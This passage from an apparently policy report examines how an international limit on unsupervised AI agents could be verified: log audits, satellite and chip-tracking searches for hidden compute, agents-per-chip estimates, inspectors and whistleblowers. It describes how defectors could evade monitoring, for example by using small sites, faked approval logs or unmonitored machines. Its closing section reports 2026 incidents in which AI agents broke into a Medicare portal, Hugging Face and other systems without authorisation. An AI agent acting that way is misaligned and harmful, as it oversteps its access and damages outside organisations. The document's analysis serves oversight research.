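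Cloud services make checking harder because the company that owns the chips often doesn't run the agent. A customer's program may run on the customer's own computers and call the model over the internet. The data centre operator can then give the verifier complete and honest records without knowing whether anyone at the customer was supervising the agent. Baker and colleagues suggest assigning blame in such cases through reporting duties. A cloud provider that reports a suspicious customer is probably not an accomplice, while one that should have noticed and stayed silent may be. To check an autonomy limit, providers would need the right to ask customers for proof of supervision, and the verifier would need the right to see it.

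### Who could read the logs

Agent logs contain customers' private data, and those of research agents may contain a company's most valuable methods. A rival state would gain a lot from reading them, so operators will not simply hand them over.

Baker and colleagues propose examining a data centre's records on *trusted clusters*, small groups of computers that both sides guard. The verifier supplies the computers and makes sure that nobody tampers with them. The operator controls the room, watches who goes in and out, and limits what information may leave. The operator loads the records the verifier has selected, and the verifier runs its tests. If the two sides agree that only a "pass" or "fail" may come out, the verifier can't take away much other information.

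A program or a person still has to read the records inside. A fixed program could count steps and measure gaps, and the operator could check beforehand that it does nothing more. But it could not judge whether a step was consequential or whether a reply showed any thought. Human auditors could, but they would remember what they had read. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors, which limits who might do the job.

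AI auditors look more promising for this task. An AI agent could read thousands of sessions and follow up odd details, and the operator could wipe its memory afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear when such agents would be reliable enough. Anthropic's automated monitor already works at this scale, but it checks the company's own agents for dangerous actions. A treaty auditor would have to detect missing human involvement in records that a hostile party might have prepared.

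Even a small error rate can make most of an auditor's flags false. If one in 1,000 sessions breaks the rule, a sample of 3,000 should contain about three violations. An auditor that catches all three but also wrongly flags 1% of the lawful sessions would flag about 33 sessions, of which about 30 are lawful. Checking more sessions doesn't improve this ratio. An operator that had broken the rule could cite the many false alarms and ask the verifier to dismiss the remaining flags. Before an agreement took effect, the two sides would need to measure how often the auditor flags work that both know to be lawful, so that they could notice a later rise.

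Baker and colleagues suggest gradually harsher responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate one part of the data centre closely, insist on more intrusive checks there, or demand a temporary pause of some chips. The payroll firm could clear itself at the first step by producing its release records, showing when its employee opened each release and which key she used to approve it. A company without such records could only assert that somebody had been watching.

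## Finding hidden compute and estimating how many agents it could run

Agent logs cover only the chips that a verifier knows about, so a defector that runs its agents on undeclared chips doesn't need to forge records or mislead inspectors.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small such a site must be to escape notice. They wrote the paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats to human survival. Their principle is that wherever enough compute exists to break an agreement, somebody must control it. They divide this job into three problems:

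1. Escape: a monitored data centre does forbidden work.
2. Acquisition: newly made chips go somewhere other than a monitored data centre.
3. Hidden capacity: chips that already exist sit in places the verifier has not found.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on escape than on acquisition or hidden capacity. They then looked for each problem's *breaking point*, the site size below which the proposed methods stop working. Breaking points matter because the smallest site that could do serious harm shrinks as algorithms improve. The paper concludes that as sites get smaller, verifiers would lose the ability to deal with hidden capacity first, while they could still deal with escape and acquisition.

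Their confidence about escape depends on inspectors being able, as a last resort, to shut off a monitored data centre's power if they cannot establish what it is doing. Under an autonomy limit, inspectors would often be unable to establish this, because logs rarely prove that a person supervised an agent. Cutting the power would also stop the lawful work on the same chips.

### What a satellite can see

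Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The equipment's appearance depends on the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts (MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
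| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s looks mostly ordinary, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing unusual visible outside.

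Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their 10 MW threshold rests on a single analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The analysis shows that public researchers can find a 10 MW site, but four misses are too few to establish what happens at 5 MW, and intelligence agencies may do better. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many other buildings the program would mistake for data centres.

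Satellite photographs are unlikely to show whether a data centre does AI work (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*), so someone would have to check each candidate by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, which is probably too low, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. An inspectorate could visit that many. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and the United States alone has millions of businesses whose electricity use would look much like theirs.

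Other methods offer limited help. Electricity records can show the heavy, constant load typical of a data centre, but a verifier needs the utility's cooperation to get them. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but they need permission from the state they fly over. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, even if it is underground, but somebody has to place them near the site. They can therefore confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a whole country.

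Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more optimistic about infrared images, because chips give off heat even when a building hides them. Scher and Thiergart add that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. This might distinguish a 1 MW data centre from an office block, though hospitals and cold-storage warehouses also run all night.

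All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They call the whole range very uncertain.

The threshold in megawatts also allows more compute each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of a Google data centre in Nebraska, estimates the site's compute at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for the computers, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. At that efficiency, a site with 10 MW for its computers would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

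*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which is far below the size satellites can find. The commentary suggests that states could declare their largest clusters first, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This might give intelligence services time to improve their search. For "loose" chips in private hands, the draft asks only for a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales.

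### Tracing chips to their owners

Analysts can also start from sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. These figures are evidently in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total. Tracing has worked this well largely because five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) hold over 70% of the compute.

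Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners, which it says include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and firms that buy their own hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of these chips too, leaving about a million that nobody can account for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

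The upper bound on hidden compute is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it treated Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the "other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole unexplained remainder.

Knowing the owner also doesn't tell a verifier where the chips are. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the chips, though its researchers were looking only for the biggest sites. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* reports Epoch's warning that many data centres smaller than 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute, and that some are too obscure to appear in any news report or database. Epoch adds that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. This is a serious gap for an autonomy limit, because the user decides whether anyone supervises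 the agents.

### Why new chips are easier to follow

New chips are easier to track than old ones because they come from a handful of known factories, while finding old chips means searching a whole country for buildings that may look like any other. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these factories could register each chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

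Chip tracking doesn't depend much on the size of the final site, because inspectors register chips one at a time. Small thefts in transit would be easier than large ones, but tracking doesn't suddenly stop working below a certain size. A secret factory could eventually evade tracking, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build one for frontier chips today, and that any future one would be larger and easier to spot than the data centres it supplied.

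If tracking works, the hidden stock of chips cannot grow, so verifiers need to search for it only once, when the agreement begins. Delay makes that search harder because more chips ship in the meantime. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips, the TPUs that Google uses, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten counted.

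China makes some of its own chips, and tracking them would require its consent. It makes few for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's AI compute and would fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.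 Most of these allegations remain unproven.

Epoch guessed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Some evidence of smuggling appeared only after Epoch made this estimate. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

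These controls were much weaker than the ones Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind. Nobody registered each chip at the factory and followed it to its destination, and reselling smuggled chips is legal in China. The smuggling record shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can be diverted when the buyer's government has no interest in stopping it, but it doesn't show that tracking would fail.

### How many agents a site could run

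A site's compute matters to an autonomy limit because of the agents it can support. A rough estimate needs three numbers:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

The tokens here are output tokens, the ones the model writes. A server can handle many requests at once, so one chip can serve several agents. The estimate of 12,500 agents on 100,000 H100s is based on eight chips per agent, which gives each agent a whole server to itself, and a commercial service would rarely run that way.

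DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for its own service in early 2025. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that the company's models generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours on an average of 226.75 servers. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The service therefore averaged 1.94 million tokens a second on 1,814 chips, or about 1,070 per chip. Each answer appeared at 20 to 22 tokens a second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Dividing 1,070 by 21 gives about 51 agents per chip.

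A benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis keeps updated gives a far lower number. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, each H100 handles 74.2 tokens a second, counting both input and output, when every user receives 50 output tokens a second. The test uses 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, so each chip generates only about 8.2 tokens a second. At 50 output tokens a second per agent, it takes about six H100s to run one agent. In the same test in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, each H200 handles 982 tokens a second, enough for about 2.2 agents.

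| Case | Agents per chip | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: H100, fast replies | 0.16 | 16 | 165 | 1,650 |
| Middle: H200, fast replies | 2.2 | 220 | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| High: H800, DeepSeek's own service | 51 | 5,100 | 51,000 | 510,000 |

The high case is about 300 times the low one, partly because agents can run at different speeds. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a setup in which raising each user's speed from roughly 25 to 260 tokens a second cuts a chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200, so the chip serves about a three-hundredth as many users. A defector could therefore run many slow agents or a few fast ones on the same hardware.

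Memory explains more of the difference. At the precision used in the test, DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters need slightly more memory than eight H100s have, so one server cannot hold the model. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, and it handled 13 times as many tokens. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, so a verifier who counts only H100-equivalents could misjudge a site's capacity for agents by a factor of ten or more. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

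DeepSeek also reused earlier results for 56% of the text its models read, which saved a lot of computation. This reuse matters even more for agents than for chatbots, because agents send the model their whole history at every step. If the payroll agent's history grew by 1,000 tokens at each of its 400 steps, the model would read about 80 million tokens unless the server reused its earlier work. The high case assumes that serving agents takes about as little compute as serving DeepSeek's ordinary customers, so it is probably too high for long tasks.

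Several things are missing from the formula:

- Agents spend part of their time waiting for tests or searches to finish, and other agents can use the chips meanwhile. This would raise the numbers.
- A stronger model than DeepSeek R1, which dates from January 2025, may need more compute per token, while a smaller one would need less.
- Agents doing AI research need chips for their experiments as well as for their own reasoning.
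- The formula counts agents and ignores whether they accomplish anything. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the tokens that AIs process in a day with those that a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing, and arrives at 7 million "digital workers". Even that comparison holds only for tasks that AI can already do.

This uncertainty affects whether satellites are likely to find a site. Running the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would take about 600 chips at DeepSeek's rate and about 180,000 at the H100 rate, ignoring any difference between the companies' models. Satellites would probably miss a site with 600 chips but would have a good chance of finding one with 180,000.

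The higher rates also weaken some checks on declared compute. At about 50 agents per chip, a firm just below Aguirre's reporting threshold of about 1,000 H100s could run some 50,000 agents, compared with 125 at eight chips per agent. In a declared data centre with 100,000 chips, one-thousandth of the chips could serve about 5,000 agents instead of 12, so inspectors would need far larger samples to rule out the same number of hidden agents.

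### Which model a defector could use

A defector also needs a capable model, and training one in secret would be expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost roughly $441 million under the draft treaty's restrictions, and that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost several billion dollars. Investigators could look for traces of spending on that scale in bank records and equipment orders.

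A defector can skip training by downloading an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Edwards and Emberson found in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by four months (listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Once thousands of people have copied a model, it can't be withdrawn under a later agreement.

A four-month lag can be a serious handicap when models improve quickly. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, for example, rose steeply between February and August 2026. If open models also lag by four months at R&D work, a defector using one in August would have had something like an April model, from early in that rise. But four months is an overall figure, and the lag could be longer or shorter for long research tasks.

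The lag between open models and the leading developers' models would not hold back a company that breaks the limit with its own best model, or a state that can compel such a company to help. The lag might shrink under an agreement. If a treaty slowed the leading developers but left others free to publish, open models would catch up. If the treaty also stopped new open releases, a defector would be stuck with old models while lawful users moved ahead, unless it trained a better one and risked discovery.

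### Is autonomy easier to hide than compute?

These estimates give some support to the claim that autonomy is too easy to hide for anyone to verify a limit on it. A site with 1,000 chips looks like many other commercial buildings from above, and in the high case it could run 51,000 agents. Those agents could use a freely available model, so a defector would not need a secret training run that inspectors might find. It may not even need a secret building, because if it ran the agents on declared chips, it would have to hide only a software setting.

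An unsupervised agent arguably gives its owner very little by itself. The limit exists to prevent a large lead, and getting one may take much more compute than a small site can hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 SpaceXAI used about 615,000 H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind used between 1 and 2.5 million. A hidden site with 10,000 would have less than 2% of SpaceXAI's total. Companies with access to the best models still buy chips as fast as they can, which suggests that ideas alone do not advance AI research very much. Fifty thousand agents running on 1,000 chips could propose many experiments, but they would have to stop to free up chips for those experiments.

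Rivals that obey the rule could also match some of what a small site gains by breaking it. If 51,000 agents each asked for approval once an hour and a reviewer spent two minutes on each request, a rival would need 1,700 reviewers on duty, or about 7,100 employees to cover the whole week. A large company or a government could afford that. Its agents would still lose time waiting for answers, and its reviewers might do poor work, but the defector's advantage would be closer to saving the cost of a large department than to having an unbeatable lead.

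Secret operations also need people. Before a company leaves thousands of agents alone with its research, somebody has to build the system, test that mistakes do not pile up, and repair it when they do. Any of those people may talk. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, argues that several detection methods together make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep a large operation secret. But it covers training spread over many sites, which needs far more hardware than running a finished model. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so this argument is weakest for the sites that satellites cannot find.

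A defector would also eventually want to use its lead. A company might release products faster than its staff could plausibly have made them, or a government might deploy weapons that its known laboratories were not developing. Such results would give others grounds to investigate but wouldn't prove much, because lawful, supervised AI also speeds up work. They might also come too late, since an AI developer could keep better training methods to itself for months and reveal only the finished model.

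The claim is therefore right about small operations and much weaker for large ones. A defector running a very large number of agents on undeclared chips needs a site that satellites have a fair chance of finding, and one using declared chips has to explain how so few employees supervised so many agents. The high case undermines this argument, because in it tens of thousands of agents could run in a building that looks ordinary from outside. The dispute then depends on whether that many agents, with few chips left for experiments, could produce a lead that others could not undo, which nobody has measured.

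The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other states had trouble detecting them. An autonomy limit could likewise exempt operators that are hard to detect by applying only to those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. On the estimates above, each operator just below that line could run about 1,650 to 510,000 agents without supervision, so the drafters would need a much better estimate of what such agents can do before they could call the exemption safe.

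## Using inspectors, insiders and outside traces

Counting chips can show roughly how many agents a site could run, but not whether anyone supervises them. The people who work there usually know, so verifiers could send inspectors to work among them or give them a safe way to talk. Verifiers could also look at what a company produces and ask whether its staff could have done the work.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

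Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, propose the most intrusive version, *Whole-Lab Inspection*, in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Inspectors from the United States and China would work in the offices and data centres of both countries' leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine equipment by hand, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.

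Choussat and Khoja argue that human inspectors could check an international slowdown without new tools, because companies already collect the evidence. Many sceptics say that a slowdown must wait for better technology, since states would accept only checks that protect their secrets and a determined state could still defeat the existing tools. Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save experiment logs. No inspector could read all of this, so AI agents would search it for possible violations and pass them to people. The company could supply these agents, but inspectors would be wise to insist on ones they trust.

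Under the plan, inspectors could limit how long agents work alone, monitor how much compute the company uses to run its own agents, and stop AI systems from starting training runs or authorising releases. To find automated research, they would check what each of the jobs using the most compute is for.

Keystroke records would also help because the data centre's logs don't show whether a person typed a message marked as human. An inspector could compare the message with the keys an employee pressed and what was on her screen. An inspector in the same office might notice that an employee who supposedly approved 200 requests in an afternoon had spent it in meetings. A company that wanted to cheat would have to keep its records consistent with what inspectors saw in person, which is much harder than forging a log. It could still move the forbidden work to machines that the monitoring doesn't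 cover. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip tracking to rule out hidden projects, but public estimates still leave about a million chips unexplained.

### What a rival would learn

Inspectors from a rival country would see a company's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja think this would change little, because states can already steal them. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on Slack, and a government can bribe them or break into the company's computers. They also argue that if a country raced ahead in secret, its methods would soon leak to its rival, which would shrink the reward for cheating.

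But theft takes effort and may yield only fragments, while an inspector with a login could read everything in order. If the two countries could already see into each other's laboratories that well, they would also need inspectors less. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the American and Russian inspections in which each side counted the other's warheads. The comparison is imperfect because a work log, unlike a warhead count, reveals how the company builds its product.

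Amodo prefers to expose much less. The parties would agree on a few claims that outsiders can check, and a company would withhold everything else, including model parameters, training data and customer data. This protects secrets better, but Amodo's sample claims concern chips, models and training runs. An inspector would need the screens, messages and conversations that this approach keeps private to find out whether an engineer read a change before approving it. Amodo expects whistleblowers and audits to supplement the technical checks.

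Inspectors may also be afraid to enter the host country. China has widened its counter-espionage law. *Counter-Espionage Law*, an article for people who inspect drug factories, warns that the authorities could in theory punish ordinary audit work and stop suspects from leaving the country. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, a German manufacturers' association said many German inspectors were refusing to visit, although China had not arrested any Western drug inspector for spying. An AI inspector would look much more like a spy than a drug inspector does. A treaty could grant inspectors immunity, but they would have to trust the host's security services to respect it.

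### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" in October 2026. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions.

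UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

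Outside testing would miss much of what such a team can see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that external evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument. But the point applies strongly to autonomy limits, because a company can break one with a model it never releases.

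Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and he expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic's figures support his objection. Its second monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. If the six evaluators spent a 40-hour week only reading transcripts, at 20 minutes each, they would read 720, or less than 1%.

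METR also depends on the companies for its access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that embedded evaluation is voluntary and that companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

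OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that these fall short of employee-level access. Under a treaty, inspectors would work for a rival government, and the company might try to deceive them. The trial at Anthropic can show whether a few outsiders can understand a large AI company, but not whether they would detect deception.

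### Whistleblowers, interviews and warrants

Inspectors can only visit places they know about, whereas an employee may reveal a project that nobody outside has heard of. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether someone is doing forbidden AI research. Scher, who works at MIRI, leaves open which research governments should ban. His methods would need some adaptation for an autonomy limit, because the same experiment could be legal or illegal depending on whether a person or an AI decided to run it.

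Whistleblowing would adapt well to limits on AI autonomy, because colleagues know whether anyone reads the approval requests. Scher recommends secure, anonymous channels with strong rewards. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money would do little for someone who can't safely leave a state laboratory, so he also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

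The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on how many insiders it has. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. At least one report that year is almost certain with 1,000 insiders, but the chance is 63% with 100 and under 10% with ten. A government could lower these chances further by choosing loyal people and threatening them.

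AI autonomy reduces the number of insiders. Scher observes that AI research currently needs both experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems can do the research. A secret project with very capable agents might then employ ten people. A company that fakes supervision, by contrast, needs people to click "approve". It might hire 25,000 employees to make its approval log look plausible, and all of them would know that they approve requests without reading them.

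Interviews could reveal some of what whistleblowers don't volunteer. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and Scher would give AI inspectors a similar power. Inspectors could question several reviewers separately, ask each to explain a change she approved the week before, and compare the answers with the log. He suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. But witnesses will probably say less in front of an official whose government is the suspect.

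Search warrants would let investigators seize computers and files. Scher notes that research tends to leave a paper trail, because researchers need to write down their ideas and results. Short notice would matter particularly under an autonomy limit, because a company can switch approvals back on in seconds but would need much longer to rewrite months of messages about how its agents had been working. Scher proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by allowing short-notice inspections that no member may refuse, but no member has ever requested one. A legal right to search may therefore do little if governments are reluctant to accuse each other.

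For companies that have declared themselves, Scher favours automated checks such as *AI-assisted code review*, in which an AI would screen all of a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation. Under an autonomy limit, the AI could look for programs that answer approval requests or write messages in a user's name, though many of these would be harmless scheduled jobs. Scher notes that inspectors would have to make sure the review covered all the code, and that the reviewing AI would have to be competent, hard to trick and certain not to sabotage the check.

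He thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work are probably the most effective ways to find secret projects. He also thinks governments could introduce whistleblower schemes and interviews fairly easily, whereas checks on what chips are doing need considerable research first. He warns that governments could misuse many of the 28 methods for political repression or excessive surveillance, but says whistleblowing carries little of this risk. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions overall.

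### Output that the declared staff could not have produced

A defector that hides its agents may still leave their output visible. A *mismatch test* compares what an organisation produces with the most that its declared staff could have produced while obeying the rule. An investigator estimates how much human attention each piece of output requires, multiplies that by the number of pieces, and checks whether the organisation has enough people to supply the total.

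For example, the payroll firm's two approvers work 960 minutes a day between them. If an honest review takes at least ten minutes, they can review at most 96 releases a day. If the firm's customers together received 300 in one day, each review could have taken only 3.2 minutes on average, so the firm must have skipped or rushed some of them. The investigator can work this out from the customers' records and the size of the staff, without seeing the firm's logs.

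Scher lists two related checks. Inspectors could compare a company's product releases with its internal records, and outside testers could look for *unexplained capability gains*, improvements that a model's declared development does not explain. These gains would be easier to interpret under the treaty he has in mind, which is meant to keep AI from becoming more capable at all. An autonomy limit would allow supervised research, so models would keep improving lawfully, and testers would have to know how fast to expect them to improve. Scher says that researchers have no strong basis for such predictions and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. He concludes that a surprising result can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation.

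The test would miss small gains. If honest firms of the same size differ in output by a factor of two, a defector that produced 25% more would look normal, while one that produced ten times as much would stand out. A company could hide even a tenfold gain by releasing its work slowly, buying a smaller firm and crediting it with the results, or hiring idle staff to make its output plausible. These tricks cost a software company money or sales, but a research project that keeps its results to itself doesn't need them.

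### Agent identifiers

Agents that act outside the company may leave traces with other people. An *agent identifier* is a code that an agent presents when it contacts a website or another computer system. The code refers to a register entry naming the company responsible. If the company also signs each request with a secret key, nobody without the key can pretend to be its agent.

If an agent damaged a website, the owner could look up the agent's identifier and find out whom to call. A verifier could gather the identifiers recorded by many websites to count how many agents a company was running and see what they did. An identifier could also name a human supervisor, although that would only be the company's claim.

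Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up a group on identity for people and agents in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments. Related standards work covers auditable records and ways to suspend an agent. The article stresses that a standard can specify what evidence an agent must leave, but not who has to comply, who inspects them or what happens if they don't comply.

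A defector would leave the identifier out so that its agents could pass for ordinary software or people, or it could use a stolen key to give them another company's identifier. Websites could refuse all unidentified software, but they would need a reliable way to tell it from human visitors, and many would not want to turn customers away. Agents that do research inside one data centre may never contact an outside website. Identifiers would therefore mostly help trace mistakes by companies that follow the rules.

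### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Several AI agents did things in 2026 that their developers had not authorised, and the dates show how long it took others to learn of them. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Two Information Age articles date the access differently. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives 18 June, while *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on emails released to the Australian parliament, gives early on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, about 12 weeks later.

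The dates usually given, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart. Because the first is in American time and the second in Australian time, the actual interval was slightly under 83 days.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. It sent its message to an inbox that staff checked once a day, where it waited for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Nearly all of those 88 days had passed before any official knew about the breach.

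In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then searched the records of billions of agent runs for other misbehaviour and found that an agent had breached an Australian government health portal. The Australian government had not noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed it.

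The Hugging Face attack came to light much faster. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, it lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. In a third case, which Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April.

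| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, 9 days after the start | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August, at most 54 days later | 10 September, 12 weeks later |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | In tests dating back to April | By 30 July | 30 July, three to four months after the tests began |

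In the quickest case, hundreds of agents took part and the victim noticed. The portal breach was small and was discovered only because the developer chose to search its own records. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the table cannot include incidents that went unnoticed or undisclosed.

Notifying the victim was also voluntary. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian account of reporting by Guardian Australia, says Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and the breach didn't come up. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later admitted the company should have told those affected much earlier.

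The Australian government has accepted the findings of an official review. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the review asked it to consider compulsory reporting within set times. Such a rule could shorten the 29 days that OpenAI took to report what it knew, but not the 54 days before that. A defector that expected to stay hidden would ignore the rule, whatever the penalty.

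Accidents like these are probably easier to find than breaches that someone is deliberately hiding. OpenAI kept ordinary records of its agents' work and had no reason to falsify them in advance, so a later search could find a breach that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI reported the breach, though late. A defector would keep few records, search them only for its own purposes, and tell nobody. The agents in all three cases also reached into other organisations' systems, where they could leave traces, whereas a defector would try to keep its agents inside its own network.

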